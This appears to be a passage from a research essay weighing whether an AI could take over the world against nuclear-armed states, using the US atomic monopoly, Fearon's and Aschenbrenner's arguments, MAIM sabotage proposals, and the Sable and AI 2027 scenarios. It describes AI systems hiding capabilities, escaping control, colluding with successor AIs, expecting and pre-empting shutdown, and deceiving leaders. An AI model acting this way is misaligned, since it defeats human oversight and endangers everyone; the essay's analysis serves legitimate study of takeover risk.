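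Starting such a project was also hard. Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence* that the physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt still doubted that the bomb would work or matter much even when the project had reached its full size.

Most workers did not know what they were making. This is some evidence for the looser kind of independence, in which a buyer hides the purpose of what it orders. But the buyer here was a government at war, which could take land, direct scarce materials to its factories and ask newspapers to keep quiet.

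Secrecy did not keep the bomb's design from Soviet spies. The United States shared the project with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, its other main ally. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, so the American lead lasted 49 months.

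### Few bombs and few ways to deliver them

The official American count comes from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers. The Soviet figures below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

| Year | American bombs (Department of Energy) | American bombs (Gartner) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
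|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

The two American counts probably refer to different times of year. If the lower one is for the summer and the higher one for December, they form a smooth series, with 50 bombs in mid-1948, 110 at the end of that year and 170 in mid-1949. The bombs were less ready for use than these numbers suggest. In April 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

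The United States had the fewest bombs when it was furthest ahead. Its stockpile grew 13-fold between 1947 and 1949, partly because new designs needed less of the scarce nuclear material for each bomb. An AI might find this kind of improvement by thinking, and it would have let the United States make more bombs from the same plants.

The United States would also have struggled to deliver its bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that in 1947 Strategic Air Command, the long-range bombing force, had half the people it needed and only 22 B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs. Some targets were so far away that crews would have had to fly one-way missions, and *The AF in the Cold War* notes that the Navy's carrier aircraft could not reach the Soviet interior. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union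 before 1949, and crews would have carried target folders that were out of date and often wrong. If half the bombers had got through and half of those had found their targets (both rates are invented for illustration), the 13 bombs of 1947 would have produced about three hits.

The government could have paid for a stronger force, but the country had just finished a world war and wanted to spend less on its military. Demobilisation cut the air force from 230 groups of aircraft to 55, of which only two were fully effective. In 1948 the armed services calculated that they needed $23.6 billion a year just to maintain what they had, but President Truman asked Congress for $14.24 billion. According to Battle, Truman feared that appearing to rearm might provoke the Soviet Union into war.

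Few Americans knew how many atomic bombs the country had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that hardly anyone could say whether there were five, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Military planners didn't know either, and one of their war plans assumed at least 100 bombs when the Atomic Energy Commission had about 50.

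### What the planners expected

American planners did not think the bomb would win a war by itself. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their thinking through a series of plans. In Pincher, a plan from 1946, bombers flying from Britain, Egypt and India would attack Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for an invasion. The planners hoped the bombing might make the invasion unnecessary, but they did not count on it. Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in November 1947, called for 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow.

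The Soviet army could have taken much of Western Europe. According to Battle, there were 175 Soviet divisions in 1948 and another 75 from Eastern Europe, while the West had fewer than 20. By then, military planners expected American and British troops to make a fighting retreat and try to hold the Rhine.

In May 1949 a military committee estimated in the Harmon Report that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without seriously weakening the population's will to fight. The attack might even unite people behind their government. The committee still favoured using atomic bombs early in a war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. According to the stockpile figures above, the United States did not have 70 bombs, one for each city, until the second half of 1948.

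### Bargaining with the bomb

A country can also gain power by threatening to use a weapon. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* explains that Truman expected the monopoly to give the United States a great advantage in world politics and did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react. In September 1945, Truman's secretary of state reportedly threatened to pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviet foreign minister did not stop stalling.

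The Soviet Union defied the United States despite the American atomic monopoly. In June 1948 it blocked the roads and railways into the western half of Berlin, and it kept the blockade going for nearly a year. Avey (2019) argues in *Tempting Fate* that states without nuclear weapons can confront a nuclear power by keeping the stakes so low that a nuclear attack would do it more harm than good. Such an attack might destroy the thing in dispute, harm friendly countries or bring new enemies into the war. The Berlin blockade fits this account. The Americans and British could avoid a fight by supplying the city by air, and Soviet forces did not shoot down their planes.

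That restraint also suggests that the monopoly had some value. Avey cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg and other scholars who found that American nuclear superiority brought real benefits in the crises of the early Cold War. Such an advantage can help limit a crisis but still be far too weak to make a rival give up its army or its own bomb project.

The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for a permanent system of control. In June 1946 it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international agency would take charge of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the controls were working. Stalin saw that the United States and its allies could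 easily outvote him, and he rejected the plan.

Bostrom treats such a world government, with a nuclear monopoly and no vetoes, as a fairly benign way of creating a singleton. It required the weaker side to trust the stronger one when the stronger side could do it most harm. Forty years later, Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile-defence technology, because the Americans would not even share their milking technology. An AI that offered to guarantee everyone's security would face the same suspicion, unless it was much more persuasive than Truman or Reagan.

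### The advocates of preventive war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann supported launching or at least threatening a first strike against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. So did some senior officers. Gentile quotes a 1948 memorandum in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

The idea reached President Truman in a cautious form. In December 1947 a board evaluating the American bomb tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, recommended that the country rethink what counts as aggression, so that its forces could strike an enemy who was preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider the change and told him that the decision was political. He never adopted it, and later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

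Historians differ over how much support preventive war had. The strategist Bernard Brodie remembered only a small, earnest minority taking it seriously. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Trachtenberg holds that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars have thought. Both may be right, since an idea can be common among bomber generals without coming close to being policy.

The most public appeals for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, called for a preventive attack and lost his post. By then the United States had about 300 bombs to the Soviet Union's five, so the military case for attacking was stronger than when the Soviet Union had none. It was also more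 urgent, because the American advantage was about to shrink.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* reports that experts had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1952. When air samples revealed the test in September 1949, the secretary of defence, Louis Johnson, preferred for a while to believe that a Soviet laboratory had blown up by accident. A leader that overestimates its advantage by three years may well wait too long to use it.

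The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, lists several reasons why the United States did not exploit its monopoly and ranks a strong moral aversion to starting wars as "probably" the most important. Another was the diplomat George Kennan's belief that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler had. Truman's own planners were telling him that the bombs might not win a war, so he never had to choose between his conscience and an easy victory. This makes it difficult to say how much the moral objection mattered by itself.

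### Whether the advantage was decisive

Bostrom writes that the United States "may have had" a decisive advantage during its atomic monopoly, or could have gone on to obtain one. Retellings tend to be less cautious. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on his chapter, states that the United States had the opportunity to become an unchallengeable global government.

In the reading group run by Grace, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it, and that Stalin might have responded by taking the rest of Europe.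 Fox agreed that it was hard to tell.

The war plans support the reply, at least until 1948. With 13 bombs and 22 suitable aircraft, the United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union, which the German army had failed to do. By the summer of 1949 it could have caused enormous destruction, but the Harmon Report still did not predict a Soviet collapse. To rule the world, the Americans would also have had to find every hidden reactor and keep anyone from building another. That would have required inspectors on the ground and an army to protect them, as well as bombers.

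Bostrom's other possibility, that the United States could have gone on to obtain a decisive advantage, is harder to dismiss. If the United States had spent as much on bombs and bombers from 1945 as it did after 1950, it might have had hundreds of weapons while the Soviet Union had none. We can only guess whether that would have brought control or only a ruined Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have struggled to. For example, the generals who wanted war needed Congress to pay for the bombers and a president to release the bombs.

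pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that an advantage hardly counts as decisive if its owner would never use it, and therefore includes "plausible political will" in the definition. This is sensible for predicting what governments will do but less useful for asking what an AI could do, because it makes the same arsenal decisive for one owner and not for another. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) is more sceptical of the advantage itself. It finds that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. However, most of those presidents faced an opponent that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so their doubts are weaker evidence about the years when only the United States had them.

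### Why an AI might not hold back

Bostrom used the monopoly to ask whether an AI with a decisive advantage would be as restrained as a government. He gave several reasons to think it might not be.

An AI might be more willing than a state to gamble. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. An agent that values every additional piece of territory equally would break even on that bet, and would take it at 11%. An agent that values territory by its square root, so that ten times as much land is worth only 3.2 times as much, would need a chance above about 32%. Humans and states usually value resources as the second agent does, but an AI might value them as the first does. People also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the result, or stop once things are good enough, and an AI need not do either.

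Another reason is confusion about the consequences. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes others hesitate before taking drastic and irreversible action. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly. A single unified agent also wouldn't have to fear, as conspirators do, that a smaller group of insiders would overthrow it. If 60 people out of 100 can exclude the rest, 35 of those 60 can then exclude the other 25, so everyone has some reason to keep the existing rules.

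These are reasons an AI might try to take over, but they are much weaker evidence that it would succeed. An American government without scruples would still have had only about nine bombs in 1946, and an AI willing to gamble on an 11% chance would still lose about eight times out of nine. An AI also might not have the goals Bostrom describes. He says only that human limits "need not" apply to it, and developers can try to train an AI to follow rules and accept limits, though their methods are unreliable.

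Most of the uncertainty of the 1940s came from missing facts, so clearer thinking would not have removed it either. However intelligent the planners were, they could not have located a Soviet reactor without a photograph, a spy or some other source of evidence. An AI today would have an advantage over Truman's planners because it could search satellite images and computer networks for such evidence, but the evidence would still have to exist. The conspirators' problem disappears only if the copies of an AI act as one agent, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did only in part.

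Bostrom's last reason is that conquering the world by nuclear war would have taken an almost unthinkable toll in lives and money, even during the monopoly. He imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other at the press of a button, without hurting anyone and with almost no damage, or could persuade other populations to lay down their weapons. Such a country would find a first strike far more tempting, but this would be true of a human government as well, and it depends on having a weapon far better than the atomic bomb. The weapon would also have to work against states that can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1947.

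## A superintelligence facing nuclear-armed states

Until 1949, the Soviet Union could not have answered an American atomic attack with one of its own. Later in the Cold War, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), each superpower could expect the other to destroy it if it attacked. Today several states have a second-strike capability, meaning they could retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. An AI that tried to take control of the world would have to deal with these states' weapons.

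In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an 80,000 Hours interview, the two guests, who study AI and national security, define deterrence as convincing an adversary not to act, either because its aim is too difficult or uncertain or because the punishment would outweigh the gain. Nuclear weapons can let a weaker state deter a stronger one. They note that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia but still cannot fully impose its will, because Russia can credibly threaten nuclear reprisal.

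For retaliation to work, some weapons must survive the attack, somebody must be able and willing to order their use, and they must hit something the attacker cares about. Pimpale lists ways each condition could fail. An attacker could destroy the weapons or kill the leaders who would give the order. It could also protect its own people with shelters and missile defences, or not care what happened to them. States try to protect their weapons by putting some missiles on submarines and trucks. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker would have to destroy almost all of such a state's silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines to disarm it.

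Destroying most of a state's nuclear weapons may not be enough to prevent retaliation. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, each able to destroy a city, and an attack has a 99% chance of eliminating each one, independently of the rest. On average two survive, and the chance that none does is 13%. If missile defences then stop 90% of the survivors, the attacker's chance of losing no city rises to 82%. With the same defences but 2,000 warheads, that chance falls to 14%. In reality the chances would not be independent. A new way of tracking submarines might find all of them or none, so one discovery or mistake could matter more than these figures suggest.

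### The claim that a lead of months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrents. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers developing a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat an Iraqi army of similar size in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

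He suggests several ways of using that advantage against a nuclear state. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines to find and sabotage the nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. There might also be some entirely new method, such as deactivating the warheads from a distance.

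These predictions mostly assume a lead of a couple of years. Aschenbrenner is more tentative about shorter leads, but he finds it "plausible" that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, since a few months might then separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI. The leading side might win before using its AI widely, by disabling rival armed forces through hacking, threatening every opposing leader with swarms of small drones, or developing new biological weapons.

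The Gulf War is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would fare against nuclear-armed states, because Iraq could not destroy Washington or London as its army collapsed. Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence has the same weakness. When Iran fired about 300 missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024, Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of them. The remaining 1% was about three weapons, which would have been catastrophic if they had carried nuclear warheads.

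His two timetables also differ in what they require, since hacking needs computers while interceptors and drones have to be built in factories. A country that made a million tiny drones a day would need nearly three years to make a billion. Unless factories could multiply extremely fast, his claim about a lead of months depends on hacking, biology and small swarms, and the more detailed case for disarming a nuclear state applies only to the longer lead.

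AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware roughly ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leading country could then quickly build enough of it to make a disarming strike realistic, and countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise argues that nuclear weapons would only provide a delay, and that states without comparable AI could not act fast enough to use it. Both arguments are about a country with a large industrial base, so they offer little support for the idea that an AI working largely apart from the economy could take over.

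### Fearon's reply

Stanford political scientist James Fearon answered claims like these in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

He starts by arguing that if people may credit an AI with any power that the laws of physics allow, every defence fails by assumption. So he looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. It could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, because it would not have the measurements it needed. It also could not predict exactly how a process with vast numbers of interacting parts will turn out, such as whether a particular war will escalate.

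Fearon then explains that a country once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm on the enemy's people, but with nuclear weapons the losing side can still destroy the winner's cities. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. An AI that made its owner richer or gave it better tanks and drones would not change this.

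To escape the auction, the AI's owner would need either a first strike that disarmed the opponent or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, since nobody can rehearse such an attack in full. An AI could simulate it, but nobody could tell whether the simulation was accurate. The opponent could also use decoys to make its weapons much harder to find. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues in his book on AI and nuclear war that combining the data from the many sensors involved may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one.

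Hacking might disable weapons or communications without an explosion. Fearon expects the damage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Nuclear states already keep these systems largely separate from outside networks, and he thinks they could isolate them more strictly. They could also protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

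He thinks perfect defence is even harder. Missiles can change course at random, and decoys can multiply the number of objects a defender has to track. An opponent can also attack without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Another state might use drug-smuggling routes to hide small bombs in the attacker's cities. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and then attacked airfields with them.

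### Physics, numbers and time

| What the attacker tries | Countermeasures that Fearon suggests | What they mainly depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and destroying every weapon at once | Decoys, hidden weapons, airborne bombers | Numbers, and time to build and move things |
| Stopping the missiles that survive | Random changes of course, decoys, smuggled bombs | Numbers, and how well sensors can track objects |
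| Disabling command systems | Stricter separation from networks, printed codes | Time to install them before the attack |

Physics supports this argument less than it may seem to. No known physical law prevents anyone from finding a submarine or hitting a missile, and Fearon says he isn't sure whether perfect missile defence is physically possible. Random choices also protect plans better than objects. If a captain picks a course by tossing a coin, nobody can predict where the submarine will go, but a good enough sensor might still detect it. Geist's point about computing describes a firmer obstacle, provided the opponent has deployed enough decoys.

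Having many warheads helps the side that wants to retaliate, because only a few need to survive. But an attacker can greatly reduce the risk by combining a strike with missile defence, even if both are imperfect. In the example of 200 warheads, the strike alone left an 87% chance of losing at least one city, and missile defence alone would have let through about 20 warheads. Using both reduced the chance of losing a city to 18%. Fearon accepts that AI might lower the expected damage from retaliation in this way. He guesses that few leaders would think the gamble worth taking, so his argument depends on their caution as well as on the technology.

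Fearon's case is weakest on timing. A worried government can quickly send more submarines to sea, scatter its mobile launchers and keep bombers in the air, but other countermeasures could take years. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. No such submarine could sail to Lake Baikal, so Russia would have to build one there or bring it in pieces.

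Fearon expects governments to respond to a new threat, as they have before, and points out that the attacker faces delays too, since turning an idea for a weapon into a working one takes a long time. This is convincing if the opponent can see the threat coming. But a government that does not know an AI has learned to track its submarines has no reason to move them.

Fearon also concedes that an AI able to control the minds of leaders or commanders would defeat all these measures, though he finds the idea fanciful and thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems. But something short of mind control might be enough. An AI adviser might only have to keep a president believing for half an hour that a warning of attack was false.

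Whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state is still disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out both positions and conclude that the effect of superintelligence on international relations is very hard to predict. They compare people who speculate about the disarmament question to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also object to Fearon's remark that nobody can usefully define something that is by hypothesis beyond conception. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk.

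The comparison with gorillas is a fair reason not to treat Fearon's list of methods as complete. But it isn't evidence that a better method exists, and gorillas never had weapons that could destroy human cities. The comparison also makes any estimate difficult, including a high one.

Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous because it might make states quicker to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state losing ground might let AI make launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a system could retaliate after an attack had killed the leaders, but anyone who deceived it could start a war. Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed.

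### A rival one step behind

Fearon mostly asks whether a state without advanced AI could hold out against one that has it, but the leader's closest rivals will probably have advanced AI too. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also worked on the October paper, describes progress as a series of numbered capability levels. AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but a lead of one level might never be enough.

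The lead needed then depends on how quickly new levels arrive. Suppose a gap of 15 levels is enough. Alder's eight-month lead would put it only eight levels ahead if a new level arrived every month, but about 35 levels ahead if one arrived every week.

The leader in AI must still turn its capability into weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt, based on the history of general-purpose technologies, that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI, so AI might not speed up factories enough to produce those numbers soon. A rival with many more drones could win even if they were slightly worse. To get around slow manufacturing and undermine nuclear deterrence,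 the leader might need a new kind of weapon or much better strategic decisions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think both may require a very large lead in AI.

Rivals can also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would protect them against the most determined operations of well-resourced states. The risk of theft is a strong reason to doubt that one state could keep its lead over another, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI acting for itself could keep its lead. A government that stole Alder would be running a copy of it. That would close the gap if the copies served whoever ran them, but if they shared a plan, the government would have brought the AI inside its own defences.

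*Against racing to AGI* also argues that an intelligence explosion could produce a very large lead but would make people more likely to lose control of the AI. The paper counts this risk as a reason to doubt that any state would end up with a decisive advantage, but the risk gives no reason to doubt that the AI itself would.

### Sabotaging the leader before it wins

Rival states might act before they knew whether a superintelligence could neutralise their nuclear weapons. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. A state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the project. It might start by secretly spoiling the rival's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks,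 and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would risk trying to dominate the others with AI.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other. However, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM means acting first, not retaliating, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They consider it practical because the most advanced AI depends on a fragile supply of chips and on data centres too big and too hot to hide easily underground. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research.

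MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts a related proposal from 2023, in which Yudkowsky called for an international agreement whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such plans assume that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and that stopping a project would prevent smarter-than-human AI from appearing. Critics of MAIM question both assumptions.

Detection is the most serious problem for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that it is bigger than MAIM's proposers acknowledge. Satellites can see a data centre but not what its computers are working on, and a sudden advance could take rivals by surprise. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that MAIM has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack is in nuclear deterrence.

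Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. The comparison is limited, because a government would notice a power grid failure at once but might never learn of a secret training run. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to agree on inspections and other ways of checking what data centres are being used for. These would help a great deal, but a state that meant to win in secret would have strong reason to refuse them.

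The faster an AI improves itself, the harder it is for rivals to detect. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, argues that AI might improve itself to superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months to years. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, though weak, also suggest many months.

Sabotage might also start a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state could misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that racing to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are right that frightened states might attack even without MAIM. But a declared policy of sabotage could also make attacks seem more normal, and nobody knows whether that effect would outweigh the benefit of agreed steps.

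Rendall and colleagues instead question whether states would act at all. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China lead in AI, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

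Another objection is that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and others could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They thus concede that MAIM may only slow a determined state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the same in the long run, because better algorithms and distributed training could eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

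MAIM also depends on whether a state that falls behind could still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, or at least on whether governments believe it could. If it could, as Fearon argues, it would have much less reason to risk a war by attacking a data centre. But an attack may be its last chance to avoid defeat if Aschenbrenner is right that nuclear weapons would no longer protect it.

### Whether an AI can be deterred

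Almost all of this work is about states that use AI. Fearon says he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten security independently. An AI acting for itself differs from a state in what it has to lose and where its opponents could strike it.

A second strike normally threatens cities, and an AI has no population. By pimpale's reasoning, a threat to kill people does not deter an attacker indifferent to them. But an AI needs data centres, power stations to run them, and chip factories to replace worn-out hardware. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. A nuclear war could destroy much of what the AI needed, so an AI that planned ahead would have a selfish reason to avoid one.

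The threat of nuclear retaliation would deter an AI more if it still depended on the human economy. Retaliation could destroy an AI that bought its electricity and rented its computers, even if nobody targeted it. An AI with molecular factories could keep working after every city on Earth was destroyed. Its independence would make it hard to deter as well as hard to cut off from supplies. Before becoming independent, however, it would have to go through a period when it was already planning a takeover but still needed human industry, and a threat could work then.

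The AI must also believe that holding back will save it. If it expects people to shut it down as soon as they discover what it wants, it has nothing to lose by attacking, even if they threaten to destroy its data centres. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to try to shut it down, and each side may have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Rival states have hotlines, treaties and decades of experience to help them out of such situations. People have no comparable arrangements with an AI, and might have no reason to trust an AI that offered them.

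Nuclear weapons are a poor way to threaten an AI in any case, because its computers are in some country's territory. Suppose Alder runs in an American data centre and starts disabling Russian missiles. Russia might well blame the United States and retaliate against American cities. Even if Russia knew that Alder was acting on its own, it could not bomb the data centre without attacking a nuclear power. The American government could cut the electricity, but only if it knew what was happening and Alder was still in one place. The Hugging Face case showed that finding out could take weeks.

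Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be able to spread copies of itself through the internet like a computer virus. Each working copy would still need powerful chips, so destroying the largest data centres could cut Alder from 5,000 copies to a handful. That would probably end its plan for the time being, but the remaining copies would still be a threat.

An AI acting for itself would also face more opponents than a state would. An American AI under American control would have to disarm at most eight other nuclear states, while one that had turned against every country would have to disarm nine, including the United States. If it had an independent 90% chance of disarming each one, it would have a 39% chance of disarming all nine. It might do better if one method worked against every arsenal, or if it could set some of the nine against the others.

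A superintelligence could also avoid confronting nuclear-armed states. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that it could send copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. An AI that gained influence this way might end up advising a nuclear state whose arsenal protected the AI's data centres. It would then depend on that government, much as Cortés depended on the Tlaxcalans.

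## Two takeover stories from 2025 and how far each depends on the economy

Two well-known stories from 2025 describe step by step how an AI might take over the world. One fills the middle chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is the "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In both, the AI relies on people for money, labour and factories until it can replace them, and then it kills them.

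The book's story begins when Galvanic, a fictional company, finishes training an AI called Sable and runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on hard math problems. By the book's estimate, a person would need 14,000 years to do that much thinking. This figure appears in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the story with a video version. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but hides this to avoid attention.

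Some copies of Sable later escape the company's control. They acquire money, rent computers and recruit people to do physical work. Sable still needs humans to keep power stations and factories running. It causes a pandemic that comes in waves, and the survivors turn to AI for treatments and for robots to replace lost workers. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent and develops molecular manufacturing, so it no longer needs people, and they die.

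In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI, Agent-4, by September 2027. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

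Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, let their AIs plan special economic zones full of new factories. The next year the two AIs negotiate what looks like a peace treaty that replaces them both with a single new system, Consensus-1, which actually serves the two AIs' aims. By 2030 its robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and in the middle of that year it kills nearly everyone.

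| Step in the story | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Sable's first run | Galvanic's money, chips and electricity |
| Sable spreads in secret | Rented computers, income, recruits |
| After Sable's pandemic | More chips, and the first factories for robots |
| Agent-4 stays in use (2027) | Official permission, a fifth of the world's computing power |
| The build-up (2028) | Trillions of dollars from investors, displaced workers, converted factories, waived regulations |
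| The expansion (2029–30) | New zones around the world, then permission to build where people live |

*AI 2027* describes an economic takeover, in which the AI gains power by running a growing share of the world's industry. It needs official consent at almost every stage. Even in December 2027, Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. Sable's takeover depends less on the economy. It acts without permission, and its final advantage is a technology it developed itself. But it gets there using chips, electricity and robots that human society provided, so the story gives little support to the idea that an AI could do without society from the start.

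### Illustration or forecast

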